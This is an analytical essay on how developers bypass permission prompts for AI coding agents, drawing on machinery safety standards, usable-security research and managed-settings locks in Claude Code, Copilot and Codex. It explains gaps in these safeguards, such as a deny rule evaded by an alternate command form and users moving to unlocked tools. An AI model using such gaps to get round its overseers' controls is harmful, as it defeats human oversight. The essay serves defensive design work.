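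| Installing a package | Speed +, fewer interruptions + | Present | High | Install packages from a checked list without a prompt; ask about the rest |
| Deleting a branch | Fewer interruptions + | Present | High | Save a recoverable copy, then delete without a prompt |
| Deploying | None | Low | High | Let the agent prepare the deployment and leave it for approval |

The column for the absent developer covers work where nobody can answer a prompt, so any task that triggers one is impossible without bypass. Under IFA's second question, the incentive to bypass is therefore high, regardless of the benefits. The worst result counts, so the prompt as a whole is rated high. By IFA's standard for machines, Manual mode is unsuitable for unattended work, however well its prompts are written.

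When the developer is present, the main problem is permission prompts for running tests. An agent may run the tests after every change, and the developer almost always says yes. An allow rule for the test command would stop the prompts, but it is less safe than it looks because the agent can edit the tests, so the command may run whatever code the agent has just written. A sandbox without internet access or private files limits the damage even if that code is harmful, so the developer no longer has anything useful to decide.

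Packages need a different solution, because installing one can run a stranger's code on the developer's computer. A team could check the package versions it often uses and let the agent install those without asking. The agent would then prompt only for a package or version the team hasn't checked, which is a better reason to interrupt someone. The sandbox should cover the approved installations too, in case one of those packages turns out to be malicious.

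For the branch, the designer can follow ISO 12100 and change the design to make the action less harmful. Deleting a branch is dangerous mainly because someone may lose work that exists nowhere else. If the harness (the program that carries out the agent's requests) first saves a copy and keeps it for 30 days, the developer can reverse a mistake in seconds. The prompt then protects very little, so the designer can remove it.

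The agent still asks before deploying. One question before a release barely interrupts a developer who is present, and many developers want to choose when to release. If the developer is away, the agent can do everything up to the release and leave it for the developer to approve in one step on returning.

Suppose a job involves 30 test runs, four package installations, two branch deletions and a deployment. In Manual mode, the user gets 37 prompts. After the redesign, the user gets two if one of the packages is not on the list.

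The designer then has to repeat the assessment, as DGUV recommends for machines, because the redesign may have created new incentives. If the agent needs an unlisted package while the developer is away, the job may still stall, so it helps if the agent can continue other parts of the work in the meantime. DGUV's checklist for manufacturers similarly covers whether a machine can restart immediately after someone has opened the guard, and whether the workpiece is still usable.

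The sandbox is itself a safeguard and needs its own row of ratings. Tests that have to contact an outside service will fail in a sandbox without internet access. A developer who runs into this problem every day has a strong reason to turn the sandbox off, which would remove the protection for every other task. Allowing connections to that one service would solve the problem at much lower risk.

Agent developers can notice such problems more easily than machine makers can. DGUV describes a vicious circle in which factories tolerate bypass as long as nobody gets hurt, no complaint reaches the manufacturer, and the next machine has the same fault. Its guide asks manufacturers to have their service staff report any bypassed safeguards they find. An agent's developer may be able to count how often users switch modes or write allow rules, as Anthropic has done. If thousands of users pre-approve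 the same command, the prompt for it is probably a design fault. But the counts can't show whether users were right to approve the command, so the designer still needs to judge how much harm it could do.

### A special mode for long tasks

Redesigning every task separately is slow, and some jobs will always include actions that nobody foresaw. Machine designers handle unusual work with special operating modes. The EU directive sets conditions for a mode that lets a machine run with its guard open. Selecting this mode must disable all other modes. Dangerous parts may move only while the operator keeps a control activated, and only under conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed. If designers cannot meet all the conditions, they must make the work safe with other protective measures.

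An agent could have a similar mode for long tasks, with few prompts but restricted access. The developer would start it for a specific job, such as upgrading a library. The agent would work on a copy of the project, without access to passwords, customer data or the live system, and could connect only to approved internet addresses. Within those limits, it could edit, test and delete without asking. When it finished, the developer would review the changes before they left the copy.

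Claude Code's bypass mode removes nearly all the prompts but leaves users to set up isolation themselves. A long-task mode would remove the prompts and isolate the agent together, so that users could not choose only one. Auto mode gives most of the decisions to a reviewing model instead of restricting what the agent can reach.

The mode should also end by itself. On a machine with a control that the operator must hold down, the special permission ends as soon as the operator lets go. An agent's saved allow rules don't end automatically. ISO's 2007 amendment lists time limits among the measures a control system can take against bypass. For an agent, permission could end when the job is complete, when the developer switches to another project or after a fixed number of hours.

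A time limit that is too short would give developers a new reason to bypass the gate. If permission expires overnight, halfway through a job, the developer returns to unfinished work and will probably choose the longest limit next time, or bypass mode. Linking permission to the job avoids this, but software jobs often have no clear end, and a developer can keep adding requests to the same session. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent finish its current job and require a new start for the next one.

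Special modes can also be misused, so DGUV tells manufacturers to make them difficult or impossible to use for regular operation. Low speed helps prevent this, because nobody wants to run production with the cutter limited to 50 revolutions per minute. "Process observation", a mode that lets an operator watch a machine working with few safeguards active, has no such drawback. DGUV explains that because this is more dangerous, companies may use the mode only under very narrow conditions, and only their own organisational measures ensure that people keep to those conditions. An operator who uses the mode for an unapproved task is bypassing the safeguard, even though the manufacturer supplied the switch.

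A long-task mode for agents would be closer to process observation than to slow setup, since it would be more pleasant to use than Manual mode. Users would have no reason to leave it, so designers should assume that many will use it all the time. Its restrictions have to be strong enough for everyday work, and it should not depend on users choosing it only for suitable jobs. Constant use does little harm if the agent can't reach anything valuable, but if the developer can give the agent access to the live database with one click, the mode will gradually become equivalent to bypass mode.

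### What the rules for AI require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. A general coding agent will usually fall outside this group. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow it, and intervene or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

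These requirements do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that, as EUROGIP reports, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the Council of the EU, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems that are part of a product from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, whereas ISO 14119 calls for designers to find out what people gain by bypassing the safeguard. British machine operatives bypassed interlocks even though they knew the hazards, which is a reason to doubt that awareness is enough. An overseer who has to approve 300 recommendations in a day may understand automation bias and still approve them without reading, because there is no other way to finish. Article 14 does not explicitly require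 testing for that incentive.

A regulator could still read such a requirement into Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which says that oversight should reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. The same idea made manufacturers responsible for bypass in machinery law. DGUV argues that when a safeguard gets in the way and people bypass it, the manufacturer should have foreseen the misuse. If most users of an AI product approve its prompts without reading them, the provider would have trouble claiming that this was unforeseeable.

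Guidance specific to agents is newer. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to define the important checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action. That list is a useful start, and organisations could then ask IFA's two questions about each checkpoint: whether people can do their work with it in place, and what they would gain by getting rid of it.

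## The view that users have limited effort to give to security

IFA's method for machines rates each safeguard separately, by what an operator would gain from bypassing it. Research on office security instead considers the total effort that security rules require. An employee who could easily put up with any one rule may have to follow dozens. On this view, people have a compliance budget, a limited amount of effort they will put into following security rules before they stop. Even a permission prompt that takes a second to answer uses up effort the user could have put into a more important one.

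### From forgotten passwords to the compliance budget

The idea grew out of research on passwords. Sasse traces it in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* to a study of the rising cost of password resets at the telecoms company BT. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) drew on 139 questionnaires, about half of them from a technology company, and on interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction company.

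Adams and Sasse put much of the blame for insecure password habits on the rules, while security departments tended to see users as careless. People who had many passwords and had to keep changing them chose simple ones and wrote them down. Half of the questionnaire respondents admitted writing passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

Unworkable rules also made people take the workable ones less seriously. Staff who had to get around one password rule to do their jobs could come to see all password rules as pointless. If the same happens with AI agents, a pointless prompt about running tests could make a developer take the prompt about deleting a database less seriously.

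Most users cared about security when they saw a need for it. At the construction company, where threats were obvious, people protected their own passwords very well. Any limit on the effort users will give to security can therefore change.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, as well as those they perceived for the company. The personal drawbacks Sasse lists include physical and mental effort, delays to the main job, having to start a task again, and the risk of getting less done. She stresses that the drawbacks people perceive matter more than those a researcher could measure, and that they add up from one task to the next.

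Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply with security rules until the effort reaches a threshold, after which compliance drops. Suppose an employee has spent the day logging in to five systems, changing an expired password and encrypting files for a colleague. By four o'clock she has no patience left, and she ignores a rule that would take one more minute to follow, although she would have followed it at nine. The rule she ignores may be the most important one of the day.

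Beautement and colleagues therefore recommend that companies manage this effort like a budget and use it where compliance matters most. They also think companies can move the threshold by changing how employees perceive the burdens and benefits of complying.

*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study by the same research group, supports the part about effort. It drew on 126 interviews at an energy company in Britain and the United States. Half of the employees shared passwords when a colleague lacked access, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". Fifty-three percent had used personal, unencrypted USB drives for data they considered sensitive, because the encrypted ones were slower. Some wiped the drives afterwards. They still cared about security, but had replaced the official procedure with an easier one, which was weaker than they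 thought because deleted files are often recoverable.

Kirlappos and colleagues then surveyed 1,256 employees about hypothetical conflicts between work and security. In one, a team with a deadline needed restricted files, and arranging access would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone in the group, although the same people rated this as the second most risky option. All four options in each scenario broke the rules, so the survey shows which violation people preferred but not how many would have complied.

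Effort was also only one of three causes of non-compliance that Kirlappos and colleagues identified. Some employees didn't understand the risk, and others could not comply, for instance because the company's encrypted drives were too small for the files. More effort would not have helped this last group, just as it would not have helped the German mould makers whose machine had no suitable mode.

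### Herley's cost argument

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice on preventing the attack that takes longer than that to follow takes more of users' time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

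Herley writes the condition as an inequality. If a share *p* of users suffer harm *H* each year, and the advice lowers that share by Δ*p*, then the advice is worth following only if the effort it takes per user is less than Δ*p* × *H*. He complains that security experts usually check only whether Δ*p* is above zero, which treats users' time as having no value.

His main example is phishing, where criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. At the time, phishing caught an estimated 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost 10 hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the loss it was meant to prevent.

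Experts and users can disagree about security advice even when both understand the danger. The expert thinks of the victim who loses 10 hours, while the user responds to the average loss of a couple of minutes.

The argument depends on good estimates of harm, and Herley admits that for most attacks nobody had them. The victim rate also reflects the precautions people already take, so it could rise if everyone stopped taking them. An average based on ordinary cases can also be far too low if a few losses are enormous. This problem is serious for AI agents, since erasing one production database could do more harm than spoiling thousands of files.

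### The cost of catching one dangerous action

The same reasoning applies to permission prompts. Let *p* be the share of prompted actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that the user stops) and *t* the time each prompt takes. On average, the user must answer 1 / (*p* × *c*) prompts to stop one dangerous action, which takes *t* / (*p* × *c*) in total.

Suppose 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes 5 seconds to read, and the user catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers. On average, the user would have to read about 14,700 prompts (2,000 / 0.136) to catch one dangerous action. That would take about 20 hours, during which the user would also approve about six other dangerous actions.

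The danger rate and the reading time are assumptions, so it helps to vary them:

| Situation | Dangerous actions | Time per prompt | Catch rate | Prompts per catch | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1 in 2,000 | 5 seconds | 13.6% | 14,700 | 20 hours |
| Early in a session | 1 in 2,000 | 5 seconds | 17% | 11,800 | 16 hours |
| After 50 or more prompts | 1 in 2,000 | 5 seconds | 5% | 40,000 | 56 hours |
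| Prompt also breaks concentration | 1 in 2,000 | 30 seconds | 13.6% | 14,700 | 123 hours |
| Reader who misses nothing | 1 in 2,000 | 5 seconds | 100% | 2,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Prompts only for riskier actions | 1 in 20 | 5 seconds | 13.6% | 147 | 12 minutes |
| Riskier actions, read slowly | 1 in 20 | 30 seconds | 13.6% | 147 | 74 minutes |

The catch rates of 17% and 5% are also Anthropic's, for testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts.

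scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports a much higher catch rate from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Players made 409,000 decisions, and the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. At that rate, one catch would take about 3,000 prompts and four hours. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and people who expect one at every third prompt probably read more carefully than a developer at work. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step. The table leaves out the time lost to such false blocks, so its times are too low for a user who refuses many commands.

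Getting users to read prompts more carefully has a limited benefit. Even a user who never missed a dangerous action would have to read 2,000 prompts to catch one, about a sevenfold improvement on the starting assumptions. Prompting only for a group of actions of which 1 in 20 is dangerous would be a hundredfold improvement, even if users read no more carefully. That group is hard to identify, and any dangerous action outside it would go ahead without a prompt.

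### Which actions deserve a prompt

A permission prompt is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the time users spend answering prompts for each dangerous action caught. Under the starting assumptions, stopping a dangerous action has to save more than 20 hours of work or prevent losses of equal value.

With the same reading time and catch rate, the danger rate at which a prompt breaks even depends heavily on the harm:

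- If a mistake takes one minute to undo, more than 6 in 10 of the actions must be dangerous.
- If it destroys four hours of work, about 1 in 390 must be.
- If it costs 200 hours, about 1 in 20,000 is enough.

Whether a prompt is worth the user's effort depends heavily on how severe and irreversible the possible harm is. A prompt for an edit that the developer can undo in a minute is almost never worth it, while a prompt before wiping a customer database may be, even if the developer reads it inattentively. Making an action reversible weakens the case for a prompt, which is why the redesign of the coding agent could drop the prompt for deleting a branch once the harness kept a copy.

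The formula doesn't include how often the agent takes an action. If prompts were independent, a prompt worth reading once would be worth reading every time. Frequency matters only because earlier prompts may reduce the attention users give to later ones.

Suppose 1 in 100 deployments is dangerous and each dangerous one wastes 200 hours if approved. If a user catches 17% of them, the permission prompt saves an average of 20 minutes per deployment. If 60 routine prompts come first and the catch rate falls to 5%, it saves only six minutes. The routine prompts have therefore reduced the saving by 14 minutes, and reading them took another five. This assumes that the prompts, rather than the length of the session, caused the drop.

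Prompts therefore belong on actions that the agent seldom takes and whose effects are severe and irreversible. A prompt is less worthwhile when a smaller share of the actions it covers are dangerous.

Some common actions, such as running code that the agent has just downloaded, can cause severe, irreversible harm. The formula might justify a prompt every time, but users would soon stop paying attention to the prompts. A sandbox suits these actions better because it needs no attention once it is set up.

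### What agent users do with their effort

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage, which give some idea of what happens when users stop reviewing. Most came from GitHub, and they covered 13 agent products between February 2024 and March 2026. The researchers classified 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

They counted user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. Six reports involved both. A report could have more than one cause, and the agent's harness was a cause in 218 reports and the model in 168, so users were rarely the only cause.

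Zhong and colleagues attribute the auto-approvals to hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but people wrote these reports to describe damage, and many may not have explained why they had turned the prompts off. In one report that does fit this explanation, a user of the coding agent Cursor disabled its protection against deleting files so that it could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

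The reports can't be used to measure how much auto-approval raises the risk, since nobody reports a disaster that a prompt prevented. Auto-approval was a cause in about 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and periods, but their similarity is a reason not to treat the 80 cases as proof that prompts would have helped.

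Zhong and colleagues also built a system, YoloFS, that follows the budget idea fairly closely. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Most mistakes are therefore reversible, so YoloFS doesn't need to prompt the user to prevent them. It interrupts the user mainly when the agent tries to reach files outside the project, such as private keys, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way.

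In another test, 11 ordinary-looking commands secretly destroyed or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it accepted the changes, which stayed out of the real files until the user's final review. But a program played the user in these tests, and a tired developer might accept all three, so users still need to spend some of the effort that YoloFS saves on the final review.

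Salerno and colleagues provide better evidence about how people ration their attention. They held interviews between June and August 2026 and based their survey on them. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of requests they hadn't expected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, while 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. People who divide their attention this way already apply a rough version of the rule about severe and irreversible actions.

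They also described running out of attention. A third (33.6%) had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another, with three hours left before a deadline, would not read anything and only tested the result.

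Salerno and colleagues had no logs to check these accounts against. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The survey options also came from the interviews, which partly explains why the two agree. Participants' claim that they read risky requests carefully is the least trustworthy, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

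Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can undo the action, and that irreversible actions get stronger warnings or a second confirmation. They also warn agent developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from those approvals would make permanent rules out of choices the user made while tired or rushed.

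### Is there really a budget?

The founding study had 17 interviewees from two companies. A sample that small can reveal reasons for breaking rules, but it can't establish how common those reasons are or that compliance falls at a threshold. The 2013 study was much larger, but Beautement and Sasse also worked on it, and it did not measure a threshold either.

None of these studies quantified the budget. In slides from 2012 or later, Sasse describes ongoing laboratory work to measure perceived effort with an adapted questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. Without a measure, the idea can explain either outcome, since one can always say that an employee who followed a rule had budget left and one who broke it had run out.

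A simpler explanation also fits most of the evidence. People may judge each rule separately and ignore the ones that aren't worth the trouble, as in Herley's basic calculation. The employees who used unencrypted USB drives found the encrypted ones slow, and they could have made the same choice if they had no other security tasks. Under the budget view, effort spent on one rule also leaves less for the next.

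If users have a shared budget of effort for security, removing the routine prompts for running tests saves time and also makes the prompt before a deployment more effective. If they judge each prompt separately, it only saves time. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same deployment prompt, one after an hour of unrelated security tasks and the other after an hour of ordinary work. If the first group caught problems less often, that would be good evidence of a shared budget.

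A defender of the idea can reply that a rough budget is still useful. A manager can see that 30 pointless prompts waste attention without knowing the exact limit, and both explanations support removing them. This reply is convincing for prompts that protect very little, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether a user can cope with five important prompts a day or 50.

### When the user saves and the organisation loses

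An employee who skips a security step saves time, but the company, its customers or a bank may bear the loss. Suppose a leaked password would take up one hour of a developer's time and 200 hours of the company's, and the developer would have to spend 20 hours reading permission prompts to prevent one leak. Skipping the prompts can then be rational for the developer even though the company would be better off if the developer read them.

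Herley's calculation can allow for this if *H* includes everyone's losses. His estimate for phishing included them, because it assumed that users bore all the losses even though banks usually refunded them. The harm still came to only about 33 cents per user per year, or less than three minutes of work at the minimum wage. When the time spent following advice is worth more than the total harm, an organisation gains nothing by making people follow it. A company also pays for the time its developers spend reading prompts, so it has its own reason to remove those that rarely catch anything.

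That leaves prompts that are worth reading from the company's point of view but not from the user's. *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* (Liu, Wang and Camp) proposes a "risk budget" that rewards employees for keeping to the level of risk the organisation has chosen. *What Usable Security Really Means* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2014) argues that companies neglect another part of compliance, which is trusting employees to do the right thing. Neither approach would help when someone uses an agent on their own and puts other people's data at risk.

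Companies often create the conflict between productivity and security. Kirlappos and colleagues found that companies rewarded productivity, set high targets for both output and security, and left employees to resolve the contradictions. Some managers considered password sharing acceptable. A company that wants developers to read deployment prompts has to accept that deployments will take longer.

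### Spent effort and habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. It can look the same as a spent budget, because in both cases the user approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it. A user whose budget is spent does this because they are no longer willing to make the effort, but a habituated user may be willing and still fail to take in a familiar prompt.

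The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the budget is spent | If the user is habituated |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks different but takes as much work | Little improvement | Attention recovers, at least for a while |
| The user has spent the morning on other security tasks | Less care, even with the first prompt | No effect on an unfamiliar prompt |
| The company rewards careful review | More care, because the benefit is greater | Less improvement, because the user still fails to notice |
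| The company removes an unrelated security chore | More care | No change |

Both explanations could account for Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5%, and so could ordinary tiredness. Players of the browser game also missed more threats towards the end of a session, but they may have been rushing because time was running out.

One interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "I stopped caring". That could be habituation, or a reasonable conclusion from many harmless requests. Another interviewee, the developer with the three-hour deadline, knew that they were skipping the review, and a more striking prompt would not have given them time to do it.

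## The view that gates should be locked and bypass forbidden

Developers close to a deadline will skip any review they can. The stricter view is that organisations should therefore make bypass difficult, detect it when it happens and have managers forbid it. This approach doesn't depend on users being patient or attentive, but it may only push them towards kinds of bypass that are harder to detect.

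### The case for a lock

Users can bypass an agent's gate with a click, and when they work alone nobody is there to object, so even a mild nuisance is enough reason to do it. An organisation may never find and remove every nuisance, but it can make bypassing the gate harder and riskier.

A simple model of deterrence makes the argument clearer. A user bypasses a gate when

*B* > *E* + *q* × *S*

where *B* is the benefit, *E* the effort, *q* the chance of getting caught and *S* the penalty. For an agent on a personal laptop, *E* is a few seconds and *q* × *S* is zero, so any benefit will do. Locks raise *E*, logs raise *q*, and managers supply *S*.

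Locks also have a weakness in this model, because users often make the effort to defeat them once but benefit repeatedly. If a bypass saves six minutes per fault, as on the German machines, a user who spent two hours defeating a switch would recover that time after 20 faults, or about four working weeks on a machine that jams once a day. A lock that is merely tedious therefore only delays bypass. To prevent bypass, a lock has to be nearly impossible to defeat or require the effort again each time.

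A company that would bear most of the loss from a bypass also has good reason not to leave the decision to the person who would save five minutes by bypassing the gate.

### From coded switches to managed settings

Dyson (2015), in *Machinery interlock standard changes*, lists coded switches, restricted access to the switch and regular testing among ISO 14119's measures against tampering.

Coding agents have rough equivalents. Rules that count only if an administrator wrote them serve as the coded switch. A company can also store the policy in a protected system folder or on the vendor's server, which is like hiding the switch, and log changes of permission mode, which is like testing for an implausible signal.

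Most of these locks work through managed settings, and some are very new. In June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that companies could remove bypass mode from two versions of its Copilot agent. GitHub (2026) extended the lock to the Copilot desktop app in July.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describe the locks in Claude Code, Copilot and Codex:

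| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | Administrators can disable it | Administrators can disable it, and no other settings can restore it | Administrators list the permitted modes and leave out the unrestricted ones |
| Users' own allow rules | Administrators can make Claude Code ignore them | An administrator's allow list limits what users can pre-approve | The strictest matching rule wins |
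| Actions the user cannot approve | Deny rules; in auto mode, also actions the reviewer never approves | Deny rules | "Forbidden" commands, with an optional explanation |
| Policy download fails at startup | Uses a saved copy, or runs without that policy if there is none; administrators can make it refuse to start | Can use a saved copy; administrators can require a fresh one | Runs without that policy if there is no valid saved copy |

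The products differ most in how they treat exceptions. In Copilot, an administrator can write an ask rule that requires fresh approval every time, even if the user has turned on bypass mode or saved an earlier approval. This locks the prompt itself, but it also makes users repeat the effort of approving.

Codex lets an administrator attach an explanation to a forbidden command. OpenAI's example blocks `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, and suggests `git clean -fd` instead, which deletes only files inside the project that version control doesn't track. A user who is given another way to do the job has less reason to look for a workaround.

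Codex also has a weaker control, the managed default. Users can change it during a session, but Codex restores it the next time it starts. A determined user can still bypass a gate, but the bypass won't outlast its purpose the way a saved allow rule or a tongue left in a door switch can.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Companies can add their own hard denials, which apply even if the user asks for the action.

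Logs can help detect bypass. Anthropic documents a log record for each change of permission mode, with the old mode, the new mode and usually what triggered the change. Another record shows whether the user approved an action once, saved a rule, refused or dismissed the prompt. If a rule or mode allowed the action automatically, the record doesn't identify which rule or mode it was. A session that starts in bypass mode may also have no mode change to record.

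A machine's control system can stop the machine when it detects a bypass, but these logs only help if someone examines them and acts.

### What locks leave open

Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes settings delivered from its servers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". Users can get around them without administrator rights on a device their company doesn't manage. Settings installed on a managed device are stronger, but a developer with administrator rights on it can edit them. The company's software can restore the original settings on a schedule.

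Deny rules have gaps too, because they match the text of a command. Anthropic notes that a rule against `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. It recommends a sandbox for file and network limits that must hold.

Locks may also leave open options that do nearly the same thing as the one they block. According to an earlier version of GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* for Copilot, disabling bypass mode blocked the option to allow everything but not the separate options to allow all tools or all file paths, so a user could have typed those instead. GitHub now lists them as blocked.

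Users can also switch tools. Anthropic points out that its managed settings apply only to Claude Code. Microsoft has tried to prevent such switching within its code editor, VS Code. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that when Copilot's managed settings apply, VS Code disables its Claude and Codex agents by default because those agents cannot enforce the settings.

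That is a sound technical reason, although the default also favours Microsoft's own agent. The default is also very broad. Developers can lose Claude and Codex in the editor even if their company manages only Copilot's usage logs. Those who preferred one of these agents then have a new reason to run it elsewhere. Administrators can now permit either agent, but its sessions run without Copilot's managed permission and sandbox controls.

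The hardest displacement to detect happens inside the approved tool. If a company disables bypass mode and changes nothing else, its developers go back to answering prompts, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw in prompts. The company would see bypass sessions fall to zero and might think it had solved the problem, when many users were now approving commands without checking them, which isn't recorded as a bypass.

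A lock is therefore most useful on a gate that works without anyone's attention, such as a sandbox. Locking a permission prompt guarantees only that it appears, and users can still approve it without reading it.

### A near-absolute block on a drug combination

Doctors often override the warnings that ordering software shows them, so Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a lock in a randomised hospital trial. The lock, a "nearly hard stop" alert, made it very difficult to order warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding.

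Researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new alert, a near-absolute block, or to standard practice. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that these clinicians ordered one of the drugs about 8,826 times and triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, as intended, after 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% of alerts in the control group.

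Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that a strong block changes behaviour far more than the usual approach. But clinicians still reordered the drug after 42.8% of the alerts in the blocked group. The measure also can't show whether patients had fewer bleeds, or whether a clinician found another way to order the drug after the 10 minutes.

The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm, while HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a trade-press report, calls the delays clinically important. There were only 342 alerts across both groups, so at least one patient was delayed for every 86 alerts, and the rate for the blocked group alone must have been higher.

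The trial was too small and too short to show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. It does show that a rule can be right in almost every case and still be dangerous in an emergency. A company that forbids agents from changing its live database may prevent several disasters, then lose an hour during an outage because the only quick repair is one the rule forbids.

### Barcodes on the cart

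In many hospitals, a nurse has to scan the barcodes on a medicine and the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. The computer checks that the patient, medicine, dose, route and time are right. This interlock looks hard to defeat because the nurse needs the matching code.

Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 types of workaround, with 31 causes, among nurses using barcodes to check medication, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for a later Dutch study. Some nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to the computer carts, and some scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them together on a cart.

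A code on the cart works like a spare tongue in a machine's door switch. It gives the system the required signal whether or not the condition it should prove has been met. The records then show a completed check, so a manager who looks only at them would find nothing wrong.

The causes of the workarounds matter more here than the number of types, which doesn't show how often nurses used them, how many patients came to harm, or whether hospitals would be safer without the barcodes. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, describes missing or unusable barcodes on medicines and wristbands, and problems with equipment and network connections. When a patient in pain has an unreadable wristband, the nurse cannot follow the procedure, and a stronger lock would not help either of them.

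Companies can make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except their own, which can block work in a similar way. Anthropic warns that this also removes the rules that let Cowork, an agent in its desktop app, save files in folders the user has connected. In sessions that ask before edits, Cowork then can't show the prompt, so every attempt to save a file in a connected folder fails until an administrator adds a rule for that folder.

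### Employees who write their own rules

In their 126 interviews, Kirlappos and colleagues found shared passwords and unencrypted drives, which are examples of displacement in offices. The official controls stayed in place, but part of the work moved outside them.

The researchers concluded that companies should let employees decide how to apply security in their own work, but conceded that this requires more awareness and skill than most employees have. Developers are not ready to write the rules if they don't realise that permission to run Python is close to permission to do anything.

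Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, looked more closely at what employees did instead of complying. They analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it.

The researchers use "shadow security" to mean the measures that security-conscious employees invent when they think they can't follow the official ones. For example, an employee may try to protect data by wiping an unencrypted drive after use, but the security department doesn't know about this and can't correct its flaws.

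The 2014 study builds on the 2013 analysis, so the two are not independent. Participants volunteered by answering a company newsletter, and people who care about security may have been more likely to respond. They also described their own behaviour. The same group later found further shadow practices at a different organisation, which makes it less likely that the first company was unusual.

The 2014 paper also argues against discipline because monitoring everyone is expensive, there are too many offenders to punish, and unenforced penalties don't deter people. The argument about monitoring is weaker for AI agents, because the software can record mode changes automatically. The argument about the number of offenders is still strong. A company where a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode can't sensibly discipline everyone responsible, although it can remove the mode.

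Some of the interviews support a milder kind of enforcement. Twenty participants said their colleagues' behaviour encouraged them to act securely, and one had learned to lock their screen because a teammate turned unlocked screens upside down. Nineteen mentioned security that came with another process or took very little effort. For example, employees in a new office with no assigned desks would have to clear their papers away because someone else might sit there the next day, which is hard to ignore and adds almost no work.

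### Do agent users go elsewhere?

There is no direct evidence of how many locked-out users of AI agents turn to an unapproved tool, open a personal account or run the command themselves. Wu, Salerno and Zhong and their respective colleagues examined what users approve and what goes wrong, but did not measure what happens after a company locks its gates. The vendors' documentation describes the locks but not how users respond.

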